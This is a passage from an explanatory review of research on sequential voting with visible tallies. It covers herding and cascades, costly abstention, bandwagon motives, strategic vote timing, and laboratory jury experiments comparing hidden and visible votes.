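Now suppose the committee of five may include partisans. Each member has a 10 per cent chance of being committed to A and the same chance of being committed to B. A vote for A is weaker evidence than before, because it may have come from a partisan. Two votes for A put the odds on A at about 3.8 to 1. If the third member is neutral and her trial favours B, the odds on A fall to 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62 per cent.

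As before, her vote for B can matter only if the last two members both vote for B. But suppose she expects any neutral after her to follow the lead. Then the last two will both vote for B only if both are B's partisans. Their votes would then be no evidence about which drug is better, so A is still 62 per cent likely to be better when her vote counts, and she should vote for A. When she expected the last two members to vote by their own trials, the same two votes were evidence for B, so she was right to vote for B.

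So two patterns are self-sustaining. Each member should use her own evidence if everyone expects the others to use theirs, and each neutral should follow the lead if everyone expects neutrals to follow it.

Ali and Kartik also had to show that nobody would want to stop a herd from starting. Suppose the first member has voted for A and the second member's trial also favours A. If she votes for A, later neutrals will stop using their evidence, so she might consider voting for B to prevent that. The evidence would most favour B if the next two members then voted for B and started a herd on it. Without her own misleading vote, that would make two votes for B and one for A, a net advantage of one vote. Her own trial is stronger evidence than one vote, which might be a partisan's, so even then she would prefer A to win. This reasoning does not depend on how many votes are needed to win, so herding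 is an equilibrium under any threshold, not just majority rule.

In a large electorate, a herd is almost certain to start, so changing the threshold for winning has little effect on the outcome. If 10 per cent of voters are committed to each side, any threshold between 10 and 90 per cent of the votes almost always produces the same winner.

When some voters are partisans, a candidate can also gain from losing narrowly. In one of Ali and Kartik's examples, 45 per cent of voters are committed to candidate R and only 10 per cent to L. The rest are neutral, have signals that are 75 per cent accurate, and start with odds of 2 to 1 on L. After three votes for R and then two for L, the odds on L rise to slightly above 3 to 1, because the two votes for L were more surprising than the three for R. A signal favouring R shifts the odds by exactly 3 to 1 the other way, so a neutral sixth voter with that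 signal still votes for L, although L is behind. Ali and Kartik compare this to the Democratic primaries of 1984, when Gary Hart won only about 17 per cent in Iowa against nearly 50 for Walter Mondale, but did much better than expected and went on to win in New Hampshire.

Herding is harder to justify without partisans. If everyone is supposed to vote for the leading option, no one should vote against it, so it is unclear how later voters should interpret a vote that does. In separate earlier papers, Fey and Wit assumed that later voters would take it as a sign of contrary evidence. At least one voter with such evidence would then want to dissent, and herding would stop. Ali and Kartik reply that the usual theory of rational belief does not require this interpretation, and that voters who allow for even a tiny chance of partisanship would ignore the dissenter.

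*Herding with collective preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) shows that the herding equilibrium also exists without partisans if voters care about the result and, even very slightly, about having voted correctly themselves. A voter who cannot change the result then has a reason to vote for the leader. However, this version requires everyone to agree on how much evidence would justify choosing one option over the other.

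Both versions assume that all signals are equally accurate. The 2006 paper gives an example in which accuracy varies. Half the voters are committed to R. Of the neutral voters, 80 per cent know which candidate is better and the rest have signals that are 60 per cent accurate. The first of three voters has chosen R, and the second, a poorly informed neutral, has a signal for R. If she votes for R, she settles the election and is right 73 per cent of the time. If she votes for L, she leaves the decision to the third voter, who may be well informed, and the chance of a correct result rises to 79 per cent. She should vote against the candidate she believes is better, so simple herding is no longer an equilibrium.

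Theory alone cannot determine which pattern real voters follow. Dekel and Piccione doubt that cascades explain the momentum of candidates in primaries. They note that bad equilibria exist with hidden votes too. For example, if everyone always votes for A, no single voter can change anything. But herding only requires voters to choose whichever option looks better to them, while ignoring the tally often requires them to vote for the one that looks worse. Ali and Kartik also show that their herding equilibrium survives when nobody knows how many people will vote, whereas an equilibrium in which everyone votes by the same rule regardless of the tally generally does not. This favours herding as a description of public elections, where turnout is uncertain.

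### A small cost of voting

The results so far assume that voting costs nothing. *Sequential Voting with Abstention* (Battaglini, 2005) showed that if people can abstain and voting has even a very small cost, visible and hidden voting generally have no equilibria in common.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms*, explain why with a short formula. If the right decision is worth v to a voter, then what she gains by voting for A instead of abstaining is

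(chance that her vote is pivotal) × v × (chance that A is better if it is pivotal − ½)

When voting is free, a strategic voter needs to know only whether the expected gain from her vote is positive or negative. Her chance of being pivotal cannot change the sign, so she can ignore it. When voting has a cost, she has to compare the size of the gain with that cost, and the size depends on her chance of being pivotal, which depends on the votes so far.

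Return to the committee of five without partisans, and suppose that the others all vote by their own trials and a coin decides ties. If the count is 1–1, the third member's vote is pivotal with probability 0.42, and voting is worth 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084 of v to her. If the count is 2–0 and her trial favours the drug that is behind, the probability is 0.21 and voting is worth 0.042 of v. With a hidden tally it is worth 0.053. If voting costs her 0.05 of v, she votes when the tally is hidden or tied, but stays at home after a 2–0 start. The committee then loses her evidence just when the first two members may have been wrong. (The others would make similar calculations, so these figures are not an equilibrium, but they show how a tally affects the decision to vote.)

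Battaglini found that if voting takes little effort and the number of votes required is chosen suitably, the only symmetric equilibrium with hidden votes is better than every equilibrium with visible ones. Visible votes may still save effort. Battaglini and colleagues note that late voters can stay at home once the result is clear, which is efficient if their votes would not have changed the decision.

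### When visibility is harmless, useful or harmful

Battaglini's result seems at first to conflict with an argument associated with the economist Andrew McLennan, which implies that in common-interest voting the best equilibrium with visible votes is never worse than the best one with hidden votes. Consider the way of voting that gives a group the best results. If any member could improve the result by voting differently, everyone would benefit, so it would not have been the best way. The best way of voting is therefore an equilibrium. A group that can see earlier votes can also ignore them and vote as it would in secret, so its best equilibrium must be at least as good as the best secret one.

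The argument fails when voting takes effort that each voter must bear herself. A member who stays at home avoids that effort while the others bear the risk of a worse decision, so the best way for the group to vote need not be an equilibrium.

Even where McLennan's argument holds, it concerns only the best equilibrium, and a group may end up in another. With a visible tally, the committee of 101 is wrong 0.001 per cent of the time if its members all vote by their own trials, and 15.5 per cent of the time if they all follow a lead of two. Both are equilibria under Ali and Kartik's assumptions, and members with the same evidence and the same goal could end up in either, depending on how they expect one another to vote.

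When voters have equally good evidence and choose between two options, showing them the tally is therefore harmless at best, if everyone ignores it, and harmful if they expect one another to follow it. Such a group loses little or nothing when the tally is hidden, and no one can follow a lead. An exception is a group in which one member may discover a decisive objection, because the others need to hear it before they vote.

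The case for showing votes is strongest in a small committee whose members differ widely in ability and know who is most reliable. It is much weaker in a mass election where voters see only a running tally, because a late voter cannot tell whether the early votes came from experts. If voting takes some effort, a large lead may also persuade her not to vote, which leaves her evidence out of the result.

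## What changes when voters want to back the winner or can choose when to vote?

A professor who votes against hiring someone may have to work beside him for years if her colleagues hire him anyway. She may then wish she had voted for him, even though she still thinks he was the wrong choice. The voters discussed so far cared only about the result or about having picked the better option, and they voted when their turn came. A voter who also wants to have backed the winner has a reason to follow a lead even when it is no evidence of which option is better. If a poll stays open for a week, people can also vote early to create a lead or wait to see one before voting.

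### Following a lead that carries no information

The hiring committee is one of the examples in Alon, Babaioff and colleagues (2012), in *Sequential Voting with Externalities*, though their main interest is in "likes" on social networks, where friends can see who voted for what. In their model, people vote in turn and see all the earlier votes. They differ only in taste, and each is equally likely to prefer A or B. Since neither option is objectively better, nobody can learn anything about quality from the votes of others. What a result is worth to a voter depends on how she voted and on whether her favourite won:

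| Her vote | Her favourite wins | Her favourite loses |
|---|---|---|
| For her favourite | α = 10 | β = 1 |
| For the other option | δ = 1 | γ = 3 |

The numbers are only an example. The model requires α to be larger than γ, and γ to be larger than both β and δ. A voter is happiest if she votes for her favourite and it wins, but if it is going to lose, she would rather vote against it.

There is no limit to the number of voters, and voting stops when one option is M votes ahead. It might seem that a large M would make the result depend on the tastes of many people. But Alon and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule and the rule treats A and B alike. In it, each voter supports her favourite unless the other option leads by more than k\* votes, in which case she votes for the leader. Here k\* is the largest whole number k for which

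α/(k + 1) + βk/(k + 1) > γ

This is equivalent to k being less than (α − γ)/(γ − β), which does not include M. The top of this fraction is how much a voter cares which option wins, and the bottom is how much she dislikes having backed the loser. In the example the fraction is 7/2, so k\* is 3 and everyone follows the leader once it is four votes ahead. If γ were 7, the fraction would be 1/2, and everyone would copy the first voter.

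To see why, suppose M is 100 and each voter has been voting for her own favourite. B is 99 votes ahead, and the next voter prefers A. If she votes for B, the contest ends and she gets 3. If she votes for A, B's lead falls to 98. From there A would win only 1 per cent of the time, so voting for A gives her an expected payoff of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. She therefore votes for B, as anyone else would in her place, so B is certain to win once its lead reaches 99.

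The same argument applies to a lead of 98, then 97, and so on down. If a lead of T is as good as a win, a voter who sees a lead of T − 1 can give her trailing favourite a 1 in T chance by voting for it. That vote is worth 1 + 9/T to her, which is more than 3 only if T is 4 or less, so the argument stops at a lead of four. Raising M to 1,000 would only add steps before that point.

A lead of four takes 16 votes to appear on average. If everyone kept voting for their favourite, a lead of 100 would take 10,000 votes on average, and the first option to reach it would be the herd's choice only 52 per cent of the time. The larger M achieves almost nothing, because the herd's choice is barely related to the result of a long count of honest votes.

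Other equilibria exist if supporters of A and B may behave differently. With γ at 7, for example, almost all voters may choose B regardless of their own preference, even without seeing a lead, because they expect everyone else to do so.

### Hidden counts and the wish to win

When the count is hidden, voters can't follow the leading option, but those who want to back the winner will still vote for whichever option they expect to win. Alon and colleagues show that this can make a hidden vote worse than a visible one.

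Suppose three people decide by majority, and each has a 60 per cent chance of preferring B. Let α be 10 and γ be 9, with β and δ both 1, so that they care much more about backing the winner than about who it is. If the count is hidden and the other two vote for their favourites, a voter who prefers A has two choices:

- If she votes for A, it wins 64 per cent of the time, which is worth 6.76 to her.
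- If she votes for B, it wins 84 per cent of the time, which is worth 7.72.

She therefore votes for B, so honest voting is not an equilibrium. The best remaining equilibrium is for everyone to vote for B, which the majority prefers only 64.8 per cent of the time. If the count is visible, the first person votes for her favourite and the others copy her. The majority then gets what it wants 76 per cent of the time, because the result depends on at least one person's real preference.

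Alon and colleagues prove that, for any odd number of voters, the visible vote does better for some values, but the range of these values shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With 101 voters, each person's chance of preferring B would have to be between 50 and about 50.5 per cent, and even then the visible vote would give the majority what it wanted only about 54 per cent of the time. If the two options are equally popular and β is at least as large as δ, honest voting is an equilibrium of the hidden vote and always gives the majority what it wants.

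Whether ballot secrecy helps depends on why people want to have backed the winner. If the professor only fears what her new colleague will think of her, a secret ballot removes the problem even if the running tally is public, because he can't find out how she voted. In the model's terms, γ is then no larger than β, and no lead is large enough to start a herd. But if she enjoys being on the winning side for its own sake, a secret ballot doesn't remove that motive.

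### When there is also a right answer

*Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (Callander, 2007) models voters who each have some private information about which candidate is better. They want to elect the better candidate, but they also want to have voted for the winner. These two aims can conflict, as in the committee of five whose drug trials are right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to each member and having voted for the winning drug is worth a bonus w. The first two members have voted for A, the third member's trial favours B, and she expects the last two to follow their own trials.

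As before, a vote for B decides the result 21 per cent of the time. In those cases it raises the chance of a right decision from 30 to 70 per cent, so its expected benefit is 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084. Voting for A gives A the three votes it needs and guarantees her the bonus, while voting for B earns the bonus only 21 per cent of the time. Voting by her own evidence therefore reduces her expected bonus by 0.79w, and she follows the lead if w is more than about 0.106.

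In a larger committee, a much smaller bonus for backing the winner is enough to make the third member follow a 2–0 lead. If 101 members vote and all the others rely on their own evidence, she has almost no chance of deciding the result, but backing the winner is worth as much to her as before. She then follows the lead if the bonus is worth more than about one 65,000th of a right decision. Even a slight wish to be on the winning side can therefore break the equilibrium in which strategic voters ignore the tally.

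If the committee of five hides its count, the two aims lead to the same vote. A member whose trial favours B has reason to think the others' trials do too. If all the members vote honestly, a vote for B will be on the winning side about 75 per cent of the time and a vote for A 52 per cent, so she votes for B whatever the size of the bonus. However, this equilibrium may not be the only one. Callander (2008), in *Majority rule when voters like to win*, found that the wish to win creates several equilibria under majority rule. In most of them the group uses its members' information badly, and in some it uses that information to choose the worse candidate.

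Callander proved that when people vote in turn, there is an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to start eventually. Unlike an information cascade, the bandwagon does not always start after one or two votes in the same direction. Every voter also has some chance of affecting the result, even if the number of voters is infinite, because an early vote can affect how everyone after it votes.

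That influence can also give a voter a reason to oppose the leader, as it did for the poorly informed voter in Ali and Kartik's example. If her vote for the front-runner would start a bandwagon, she may vote for the rival instead so that more evidence can come out. Callander calls his voters' counterintuitive incentives "buyers' remorse", a term commentators had used for voters in American primaries.

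Callander also found that simultaneous voting was better than voting in turn in tight races, but that voting in turn was better in lopsided ones because bandwagons formed. He connected this with the argument over "front-loading" in American primaries, where states move their votes earlier and more of them vote at the same time. Alon and colleagues found exceptions even in tight races, as in the group of three, but their voters differ in taste and have no right answer to find.

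An earlier version of the work, Callander (2002), in *Voting and Electoral Competition*, concluded that bandwagons start only if voters want to back the winner as well as choose the better candidate. That conclusion depends on the model, since Ali and Kartik found herding equilibria among voters who have no wish to back the winner. Votes that follow a leader are therefore not enough to show that people like to back winners.

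### Hurrying to lead or waiting to save effort

*Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) studies what happens when voters can choose when to vote. Suppose a residents' association is voting on a new playground. Anna is in favour, Ben is against, and Carl has no opinion. There are two rounds of voting, and everyone sees the count after the first. Anna and Ben can vote in either round or not at all, but they cannot change a vote after casting it. Each gets 1 if their side wins and −1 if it loses. A coin decides a tie, so a tie is worth 0 on average. Voting subtracts c from this payoff, where c is less than 1.

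Carl votes for whichever side is ahead when he arrives, and tosses a coin if they are tied. He arrives in the first round with probability q₁ and in the second with probability q₂, and otherwise does not vote. The count does not show who cast which vote, so Ben may not be able to tell whether a single vote for the playground came from Anna or from Carl.

Anna may win Carl over by voting early, but if she waits, she can see whether her vote is still needed and save herself the trouble of voting if it isn't.

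Suppose first that Carl never comes early. Let him come in the second round half the time, and let voting cost 0.2. If Anna votes early and Ben waits, Carl will follow Anna if he comes. The most that Ben can then achieve with a late vote is a tie, and only if Carl stays away. A late vote is worth −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7 to Ben, which is still better than the −1 he gets by giving up. These are Anna's average payoffs:

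| | Ben votes early | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Anna votes early | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Anna waits | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna gains 0.5 by voting early, which is the chance that Carl comes and can be swayed. The same is true of Ben, so both vote early. The count is then 1–1, and Carl tosses a coin if he comes. Each of them has given up 0.2 by voting early, and neither side is more likely to win than if both had stayed at home.

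They also vote early if the cost is 0.8. Ben would no longer respond to Anna's early vote, since voting late would cost him more than the chance of a tie is worth. Anna therefore gets 0.2 by voting early if Ben waits. If he votes early, she gets −0.8 by doing the same and −1 by not voting. So both vote early and get −0.8, although each would have had 0 if neither had voted. Yaish and colleagues prove that early voting is the equilibrium, whatever voting costs, whenever Carl can come only in the second round.

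If the count is hidden, an early vote cannot sway Carl, so there is no reason to vote early. Anna and Ben then vote if the cost is below 1 − q/2, where q is Carl's total chance of voting. If q is one half, that limit is 0.75. At a cost of 0.2 they both still vote, so hiding the count changes nothing for them. At a cost of 0.8 they both stay at home, and each saves 0.8.

### When everyone waits

The result is different if Carl usually comes early, before anyone can influence him. Suppose he comes in the first round 80 per cent of the time and in the second 10 per cent. There is now an equilibrium in which Anna and Ben both wait, if voting costs at least 0.4.

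If Ben and Anna see that Carl has already voted for the playground, Ben votes against it with probability c, and Anna votes for it with probability 1 − c. Ben, whose side is behind, votes more often when voting is a greater burden because Anna is then more likely to rely on Carl's vote and not vote herself, which gives Ben a better chance of forcing a tie. When the burden is small, Anna is likely to vote too, and that would make Ben's vote useless.

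If nobody has voted in the first round, they both vote in the second if the cost of voting is at most 0.75, and both abstain if it is higher. Yaish and colleagues call these patterns of waiting "late-bloomer" equilibria. They also prove that in some equilibria voters choose at random between voting early and waiting.

If voting costs 0.5, Anna averages −0.30 by waiting and −0.35 by voting early. If it costs 0.2, she averages −0.12 by waiting and −0.02 by voting early, so she would no longer wait. Averaged over different values of q₁ and q₂, the cost has to reach 0.57 for waiting to be the better choice in the equilibria where both vote after an empty first round, and 0.76 in those where neither does. These are high costs when a win is worth only 1. If voting costs very little, the model can produce universal waiting only if nearly all the people who might be swayed have already voted. The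 model is therefore a doubtful explanation for late votes that take one click, although many DAO votes also carry a transaction fee.

Hiding the count would make Anna and Ben worse off here. At a voting cost of 0.5, both would vote and each would end up with −0.50, compared with −0.30 if they can wait and see the count. A visible count can prevent unnecessary votes when Carl comes early, although it encourages wasteful early votes when he comes late.

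Yaish and colleagues intend their three voters to represent three equal-sized voting blocs, but the members of a real bloc decide individually. In a bloc of a thousand playground supporters, each would prefer that the other 999 make the effort to create an early lead. A campaign might organize them, but the three-voter game does not show that they would turn out on their own. The game also assumes that undecided voters follow the leader. If enough of them preferred to help the side that was behind, an early vote could do more harm than good.

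### Three candidates and two voting days

An early vote can backfire even if nobody likes underdogs. In *The Strategic Dis/advantage of Voting Early*, Dekel and Piccione (2014) analysed a contest between three equally popular candidates. Each voter chooses which of two periods to vote in before she knows which candidate she will prefer, much as American states set their primary dates in advance. Her payoff is 1 if her favourite wins, x if her second choice wins, and 0 if her last choice wins. Voters' preferences are independent, so early votes carry no information about the candidates' quality.

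Waiting has an obvious advantage: a voter can see how others voted before she chooses. Suppose four of five voters have split two and two between candidates B and C, and the fifth prefers A. In a simultaneous vote she would have voted for A, and a coin toss would have decided between B and C. If she votes last, she can make her second choice win, which is worth x to her, instead of the x/2 she would get on average from the coin toss. This situation arises about 7 per cent of the time.

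Voting early can work against a voter if it knocks out a rival to her candidate. Suppose an early vote for A helps to put C out of the running. C's supporters will then move to their second choices, on average half to A and half to B. For a supporter of A, that is like adding more people to a two-way contest, which makes her own vote less likely to matter. She would have done better to let them waste their votes on C.

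This reasoning applies if people stay with their favourite while it can still win, which makes sense when x is small. Dekel and Piccione prove that, with at least six voters, every equilibrium then gives the same result as one in which everyone votes in the last period. A visible tally doesn't change the result because either no one votes early or the early votes don't make the tally useful.

If x is close to 1, voters mainly want to keep out their last choice. One early vote for A can then attract people who rank A second, because A now looks most likely to beat the candidate they like least. Somebody will therefore want to vote early, but if everyone did, somebody else would gain by waiting. Dekel and Piccione prove that, in pure-strategy equilibria that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, some people vote in each period.

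A visible count can also help a divided majority unite. Suppose 40 of 100 voters support C, while the other 60 are split equally between A and B and all like C least. If everyone votes honestly and at the same time, C wins with 40 votes, although it would lose to either A or B alone. If some supporters of A and B wait, they can see which of the two is ahead and vote for that one. *Strategic Sequential Voting* argues that letting people choose when to vote makes such outcomes less likely. It also lets them show how strongly they feel, since a voter who likes B almost as much as A loses little by waiting. Hiding the count would remove these benefits.

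### Publishing turnout without the score

Officials can also release the number of people who have voted without saying how they voted. *Large elections and interim turnout* (Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2023) models a large electorate in which voting is equally burdensome for everyone but preferences differ. One group votes first, and a second group learns the first group's turnout before voting. In one equilibrium, each of the two options wins half the time, just as when officials release nothing. Yaish and colleagues explain that both options have the same expected number of votes. If one has more supporters, they must therefore turn out at a lower rate. Turnout figures might still favour one side in another equilibrium, but the result shows that a large electorate need not react to them in a way that changes who is likely to win.

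*Information Disclosure in Elections with Sequential Costly Participation* compares releasing nothing, turnout alone and the full count. It finds that any of the three rules can give a candidate the best or the worst chance of winning, depending on how popular she was beforehand. A candidate's view of what officials should publish may therefore reflect her own chances of winning.

A contest with two voters shows why publishing information during voting can help. Each voter is equally likely to support either side, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and each voter's private cost of voting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the second voter learns nothing about the first, each votes when her cost is below one third. Even when they support the same side, both stay at home one time in nine, and a coin toss may then pick the side neither wanted. If the second voter can see the first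 one's choice, she stays at home only when her side is already ahead, so two voters who agree never lose. The average benefit per person, after subtracting the cost of voting, rises from 0.611 to 0.625. In this example, learning only whether the first person has voted works just as well.

A visible count can be useful for the same reason when everyone's preferences are known. Suppose three people prefer A, two prefer B, and voting takes a very small effort. If the votes are hidden and everyone votes, B's supporters may as well stay at home. Two of A's supporters can then stay at home too, which gives B's supporters a reason to vote. Desmedt and Elkind (2018) show in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* that no fixed choice of who votes is stable in such a case. If people vote one by one and can see the count, the majority's favourite always wins. With three or more candidates,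 however, a voter may abstain for tactical reasons or even vote for her least favourite candidate.

In these models, voting takes effort, so supporters of a leading side have a reason to abstain and rely on others to vote. Yet *Bandwagons in Costly Elections* cites four studies in which supporters of the expected winner abstained less often than supporters of the expected loser. One explanation it discusses is that people enjoy voting for a winner, which would make voting more attractive to the leading side's supporters.

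## What do laboratory experiments show?

In a real election, it is hard to tell why a late voter chose the leading candidate. Earlier votes may have changed her mind, she may like winners, or she may have preferred that candidate all along. Experimenters can separate some of these reasons because they control the participants' evidence and preferences. In a typical experiment, they secretly choose between two cups of marbles, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. Each student privately sees one marble from the chosen cup, and the students then take turns saying which cup they think it is. If a student who saw a blue marble says "red" after two others have said "red", the experimenters know she went against her own evidence.

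### Paying for a right answer or a right majority

Anderson and Holt ran an experiment of this kind in 1997 and paid each person for her own correct answer. Cascades generally formed as Bayes' rule predicts, according to Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, then compared three ways of paying people:

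- Each person earned money if her own answer was right, as in 1997.
- Everyone earned money if the majority was right.
- Each person earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right.

Cascades formed again under the first rule, where people answered for themselves. They were far rarer under the second, where people shared in a group decision, and common under the third. People therefore relied much more on their own signals when they shared in a group decision. A general liking for conformity cannot explain this difference, since it would have affected people under both rules.

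Strategic voters should behave this way, but a simpler explanation is that one vote often makes no difference when the majority's answer decides the pay, so someone who trusts her own marble too much loses little. Under either explanation, the cascade model probably overstates the errors of people who care only about the group's decision.

The third rule shows that people will conform for money, but not whether they would do so without it.

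### Unanimous juries

Dekel and Piccione's theorem implies that showing jurors the earlier votes should make no difference when conviction requires a unanimous vote. Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) tested this with 222 students in juries of three or six. Each juror received a "guilty" or "innocent" signal that was right about 70 per cent of the time. In most sessions, a right verdict earned each juror $1 and a wrong one 10 cents.

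In theory, a juror with an innocent signal should sometimes vote to convict. In a jury of three, her vote matters only if both of the others vote to convict. If they vote by their own signals, their two guilty signals outweigh her innocent one, and she should convict. But she should acquit if they always vote to convict, because their votes are then no evidence of guilt. She has equal reason to convict or acquit when jurors with innocent signals vote to convict 31 per cent of the time. In a jury of six, the figure is 65 per cent.

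The table gives the share of jurors with innocent signals who voted to convict. The ranges cover juries that stayed together and juries that changed members every round. The figures for visible votes include only jurors who had heard no vote to acquit.

| Jury size | Predicted | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 31–32% | 35–36% | 39–44% |
| Six | 65–66% | 48–52% | 50–62% |

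Many students voted against their own signals, more often in the larger juries, as the theory predicts. Making votes visible had a modest effect. Juries of six convicted more of the guilty when votes were visible (33 to 38 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when hidden) but acquitted fewer of the innocent (87 per cent, compared with 97 to 99 per cent). If half of all defendants are guilty, both kinds of jury are right 60 to 63 per cent of the time.

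Ali and colleagues suggest that later jurors with innocent signals copied earlier votes to convict. If so, the copying replaced some wrongful acquittals with wrongful convictions and left the number of mistakes about the same. They did not test whether the differences could be due to chance, because the same people voted in many rounds. Some of the comparisons also mix different groups of students. For juries whose members changed, the hidden votes came from Caltech in 1997 and the visible ones from UCLA ten years later. The juries that stayed together all came from UCLA in 2003. In the six-person juries among them, jurors with innocent signals voted to convict 52 per cent of the time when votes were hidden and 50 per cent when they were visible.

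### Juries of twelve

Anderson and colleagues, whose universities were William & Mary, Virginia and Tampere, found much larger differences. They recruited 192 William & Mary undergraduates for juries of twelve; 120 of them voted in turn and 72 voted simultaneously. Each jury decided 20 cases. Ten required a unanimous vote to convict, and the other ten required ten votes out of twelve. Each juror's marble was right 75 per cent of the time. A right verdict paid her $4, a wrongful acquittal $2 and a wrongful conviction nothing, so convicting was worthwhile only if the defendant was at least two-thirds likely to be guilty. (The students heard only about red and blue cups, never about guilt.)

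| Signal and votes needed | Predicted votes to convict | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, all twelve | 72% | 19% | 56% |
| Innocent, ten of twelve | 39% | 15% | 35% |
| Guilty, all twelve | 100% | 78% | 97% |
| Guilty, ten of twelve | 100% | 80% | 93% |

In every row, jurors who heard earlier votes were more likely to convict than jurors in a hidden vote, and came closer to what strategic voters would do. In the equilibrium that Dekel and Piccione describe, the last two columns would be the same. Anderson and colleagues explain that few jurors in a hidden vote seem to imagine that nearly everyone else is voting to convict, while jurors who hear the guilty votes don't have to imagine them.

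These jurors may have been thinking about when their votes would count, or they may simply have been learning from the others. Either could lead a juror with an innocent signal to convict after a run of guilty votes. The two lead to different votes when ten votes are needed to convict, the first juror votes to acquit and the second has a guilty signal. A juror who only wants her own vote to be right should acquit, because the two signals cancel out and even odds are not enough to convict. A strategic juror should vote to convict, because her vote matters only if nine of the other eleven do too. In 35 of the 41 cases where a juror with a guilty signal had reason to join a cascade of acquittals, she voted to convict instead of herding. These jurors may have been strategic, or they may have just trusted their own signals.

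Jurors with innocent signals were much more willing to follow guilty votes. When the cascade model predicted they would, they did so in 87 of 105 cases under unanimity and in 87 of 137 when ten votes were enough. Jurors' own signals still influenced them more than any single vote they heard. Under the ten-vote rule, a guilty signal raised a juror's chance of voting to convict by about 39 percentage points, while each additional guilty vote raised it by about 5.

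Some of the resulting cascades were wrong. In one jury, all twelve jurors voted to convict an innocent defendant, even though eight of the twelve marbles, including the first four, pointed to innocence.

Even so, the juries with visible votes were right more often, in 136 of 200 cases (68 per cent) against 69 of 120 (57.5 per cent) for the juries with hidden votes. Under unanimity, the juries with hidden votes were right in 65 per cent of cases against 61 per cent for those with visible votes, but they acquitted every defendant, and 39 of the 60 happened to be innocent. If half the defendants had been innocent, the juries with hidden votes would have been right 50 per cent of the time and those with visible votes about 62 per cent. With ten votes needed, the same adjustment gives 53 per cent for hidden votes and 76 per cent for visible ones.

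This is strong evidence for showing votes, but the advantage depends heavily on the voting rule. Juries with hidden votes did badly because they hardly ever convicted anyone. At the rates in the table, the chance that all twelve jurors would vote to convict a guilty defendant was about 0.4 per cent. Lowering the number of votes needed to convict would have helped much more than showing the tally. If every juror had voted according to her own marble and seven votes had been enough to convict, juries with hidden votes would have been right about 97 per cent of the time.

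Group members can also share their evidence through a straw poll, a trial vote that does not count. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey had juries hold one before the real vote. Anderson and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of the jurors revealed their true signals in the poll. Unless it was tied, 83 per cent then voted with its result. A straw poll lets every juror learn about the others' evidence before the real vote, whereas the first juror in a sequential vote has to decide without that information.

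### When voting costs money

The jurors in the experiments above could not abstain. In *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing of Voting Mechanisms*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2007) studied groups of three whose members could save money by not voting. The 2005 version of the paper describes an experiment with 69 students, whose signals were right 75 per cent of the time. Each member earned 50 cents if the group decided correctly and 10 cents if it did not. Voting cost either 2 or 8 cents.

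When votes were visible, people rarely copied one another. They voted against their own signals in only 27 of 1,860 decisions. Instead, they responded to earlier votes by abstaining. When a vote for the option she favoured could not have changed the result, the third voter abstained 95 per cent of the time (270 of 283 cases), which agrees closely with the theory. But she also abstained about a third of the time when her vote could have decided the result.

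Second voters should abstain if the first vote agrees with their signal, and always vote if it disagrees. When voting cost 2 cents, 72 per cent of those whose signal agreed with the first vote abstained, but so did 41 per cent of those whose signal disagreed. At 8 cents, the figures were 87 and 69 per cent. When votes were hidden, 39 per cent abstained at 2 cents and 68 per cent at 8 cents, nearly the same as among second voters whose signal disagreed. Seeing an opposing vote therefore barely changed whether these second voters voted, although the group needed their evidence.

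First voters also departed from the theory. When voting cost 2 cents, they should always have voted, but 34 per cent abstained. When it cost 8 cents, they should have abstained and left the decision to the third voter, but only 47 per cent did. Battaglini and colleagues explained much of the behaviour with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more money.

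Each group's score was how often it chose the option that its three signals together favoured, with a tie counting as half. When voting cost 2 cents, groups with visible votes scored 85 per cent and groups with hidden votes scored 80. When it cost 8 cents, the scores were 77 and 73. Chance could explain both differences. Visible votes had a clear advantage only when all three signals agreed, so that there was no contrary evidence to lose. After subtracting the cost of voting, groups of three with visible votes earned about 6 cents more per round when voting cost 2 cents and about 3 cents more when it cost 8, though chance could also explain the second difference.

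Late voters benefited most from the visible order. The third voter earned 0.8 cents more per round than the first when voting cost 2 cents, and 1.9 cents more when it cost 8. Everyone in a group received the same reward for its decision, so the difference came from how often each person paid to vote. Even the first voters did about as well as people in the hidden votes, or slightly better, so there is little sign that the visible order made anyone worse off.

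An experiment by Morton and Williams (1999) suggests that early results can be more useful when there are three candidates. They modelled American primaries, in which voters in different states may have different information. According to Anderson and colleagues, later voters learned from the early results and made choices that better matched their preferences.

### Backing a winner for its own sake

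Hung and Plott paid people to agree with the majority. In *What Motivates Bandwagon Voting Behavior*, Morton and Ou (2014) tested whether people would vote for the winning side even when it reduced their own earnings. They divided 120 New York University students into electorates of ten. Each student supported party A or party B throughout, and received $20 if that party won and $5 if it lost. Voting cost $2. Everyone knew what each result would pay, so students had no private evidence to infer from one another's votes.

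To choose the winner, a student drew ballots from a box at random, so any vote for a party improved its chances. A supporter of B who voted for A was therefore paying $2 to make her own loss more likely. She might still do so out of generosity, or because she liked to be on the winning side. Morton and Ou used two kinds of electorate to tell these motives apart:

- In the first, A had six supporters and B had four, and a single ballot decided the result. A win for A paid the group $140 in all, and a win for B only $110. A supporter of B might vote for A either to help the larger group or to back the likely winner.
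- In the second, each party had five supporters, but B won only if two ballots in a row were for B. This made A the favourite, although either result paid the group $125. Generosity was then no reason for B's supporters to vote for A.

Each kind of electorate voted under three conditions. In the first, ballots were secret and nobody learned how the group had voted in earlier rounds. In the second, ballots were secret, but everyone saw the count after each round. In the third, the experimenters wrote each person's vote on a whiteboard. People voted at the same time in every round, so nobody saw a running tally, and those who saw counts knew only how the same group had voted in earlier rounds.

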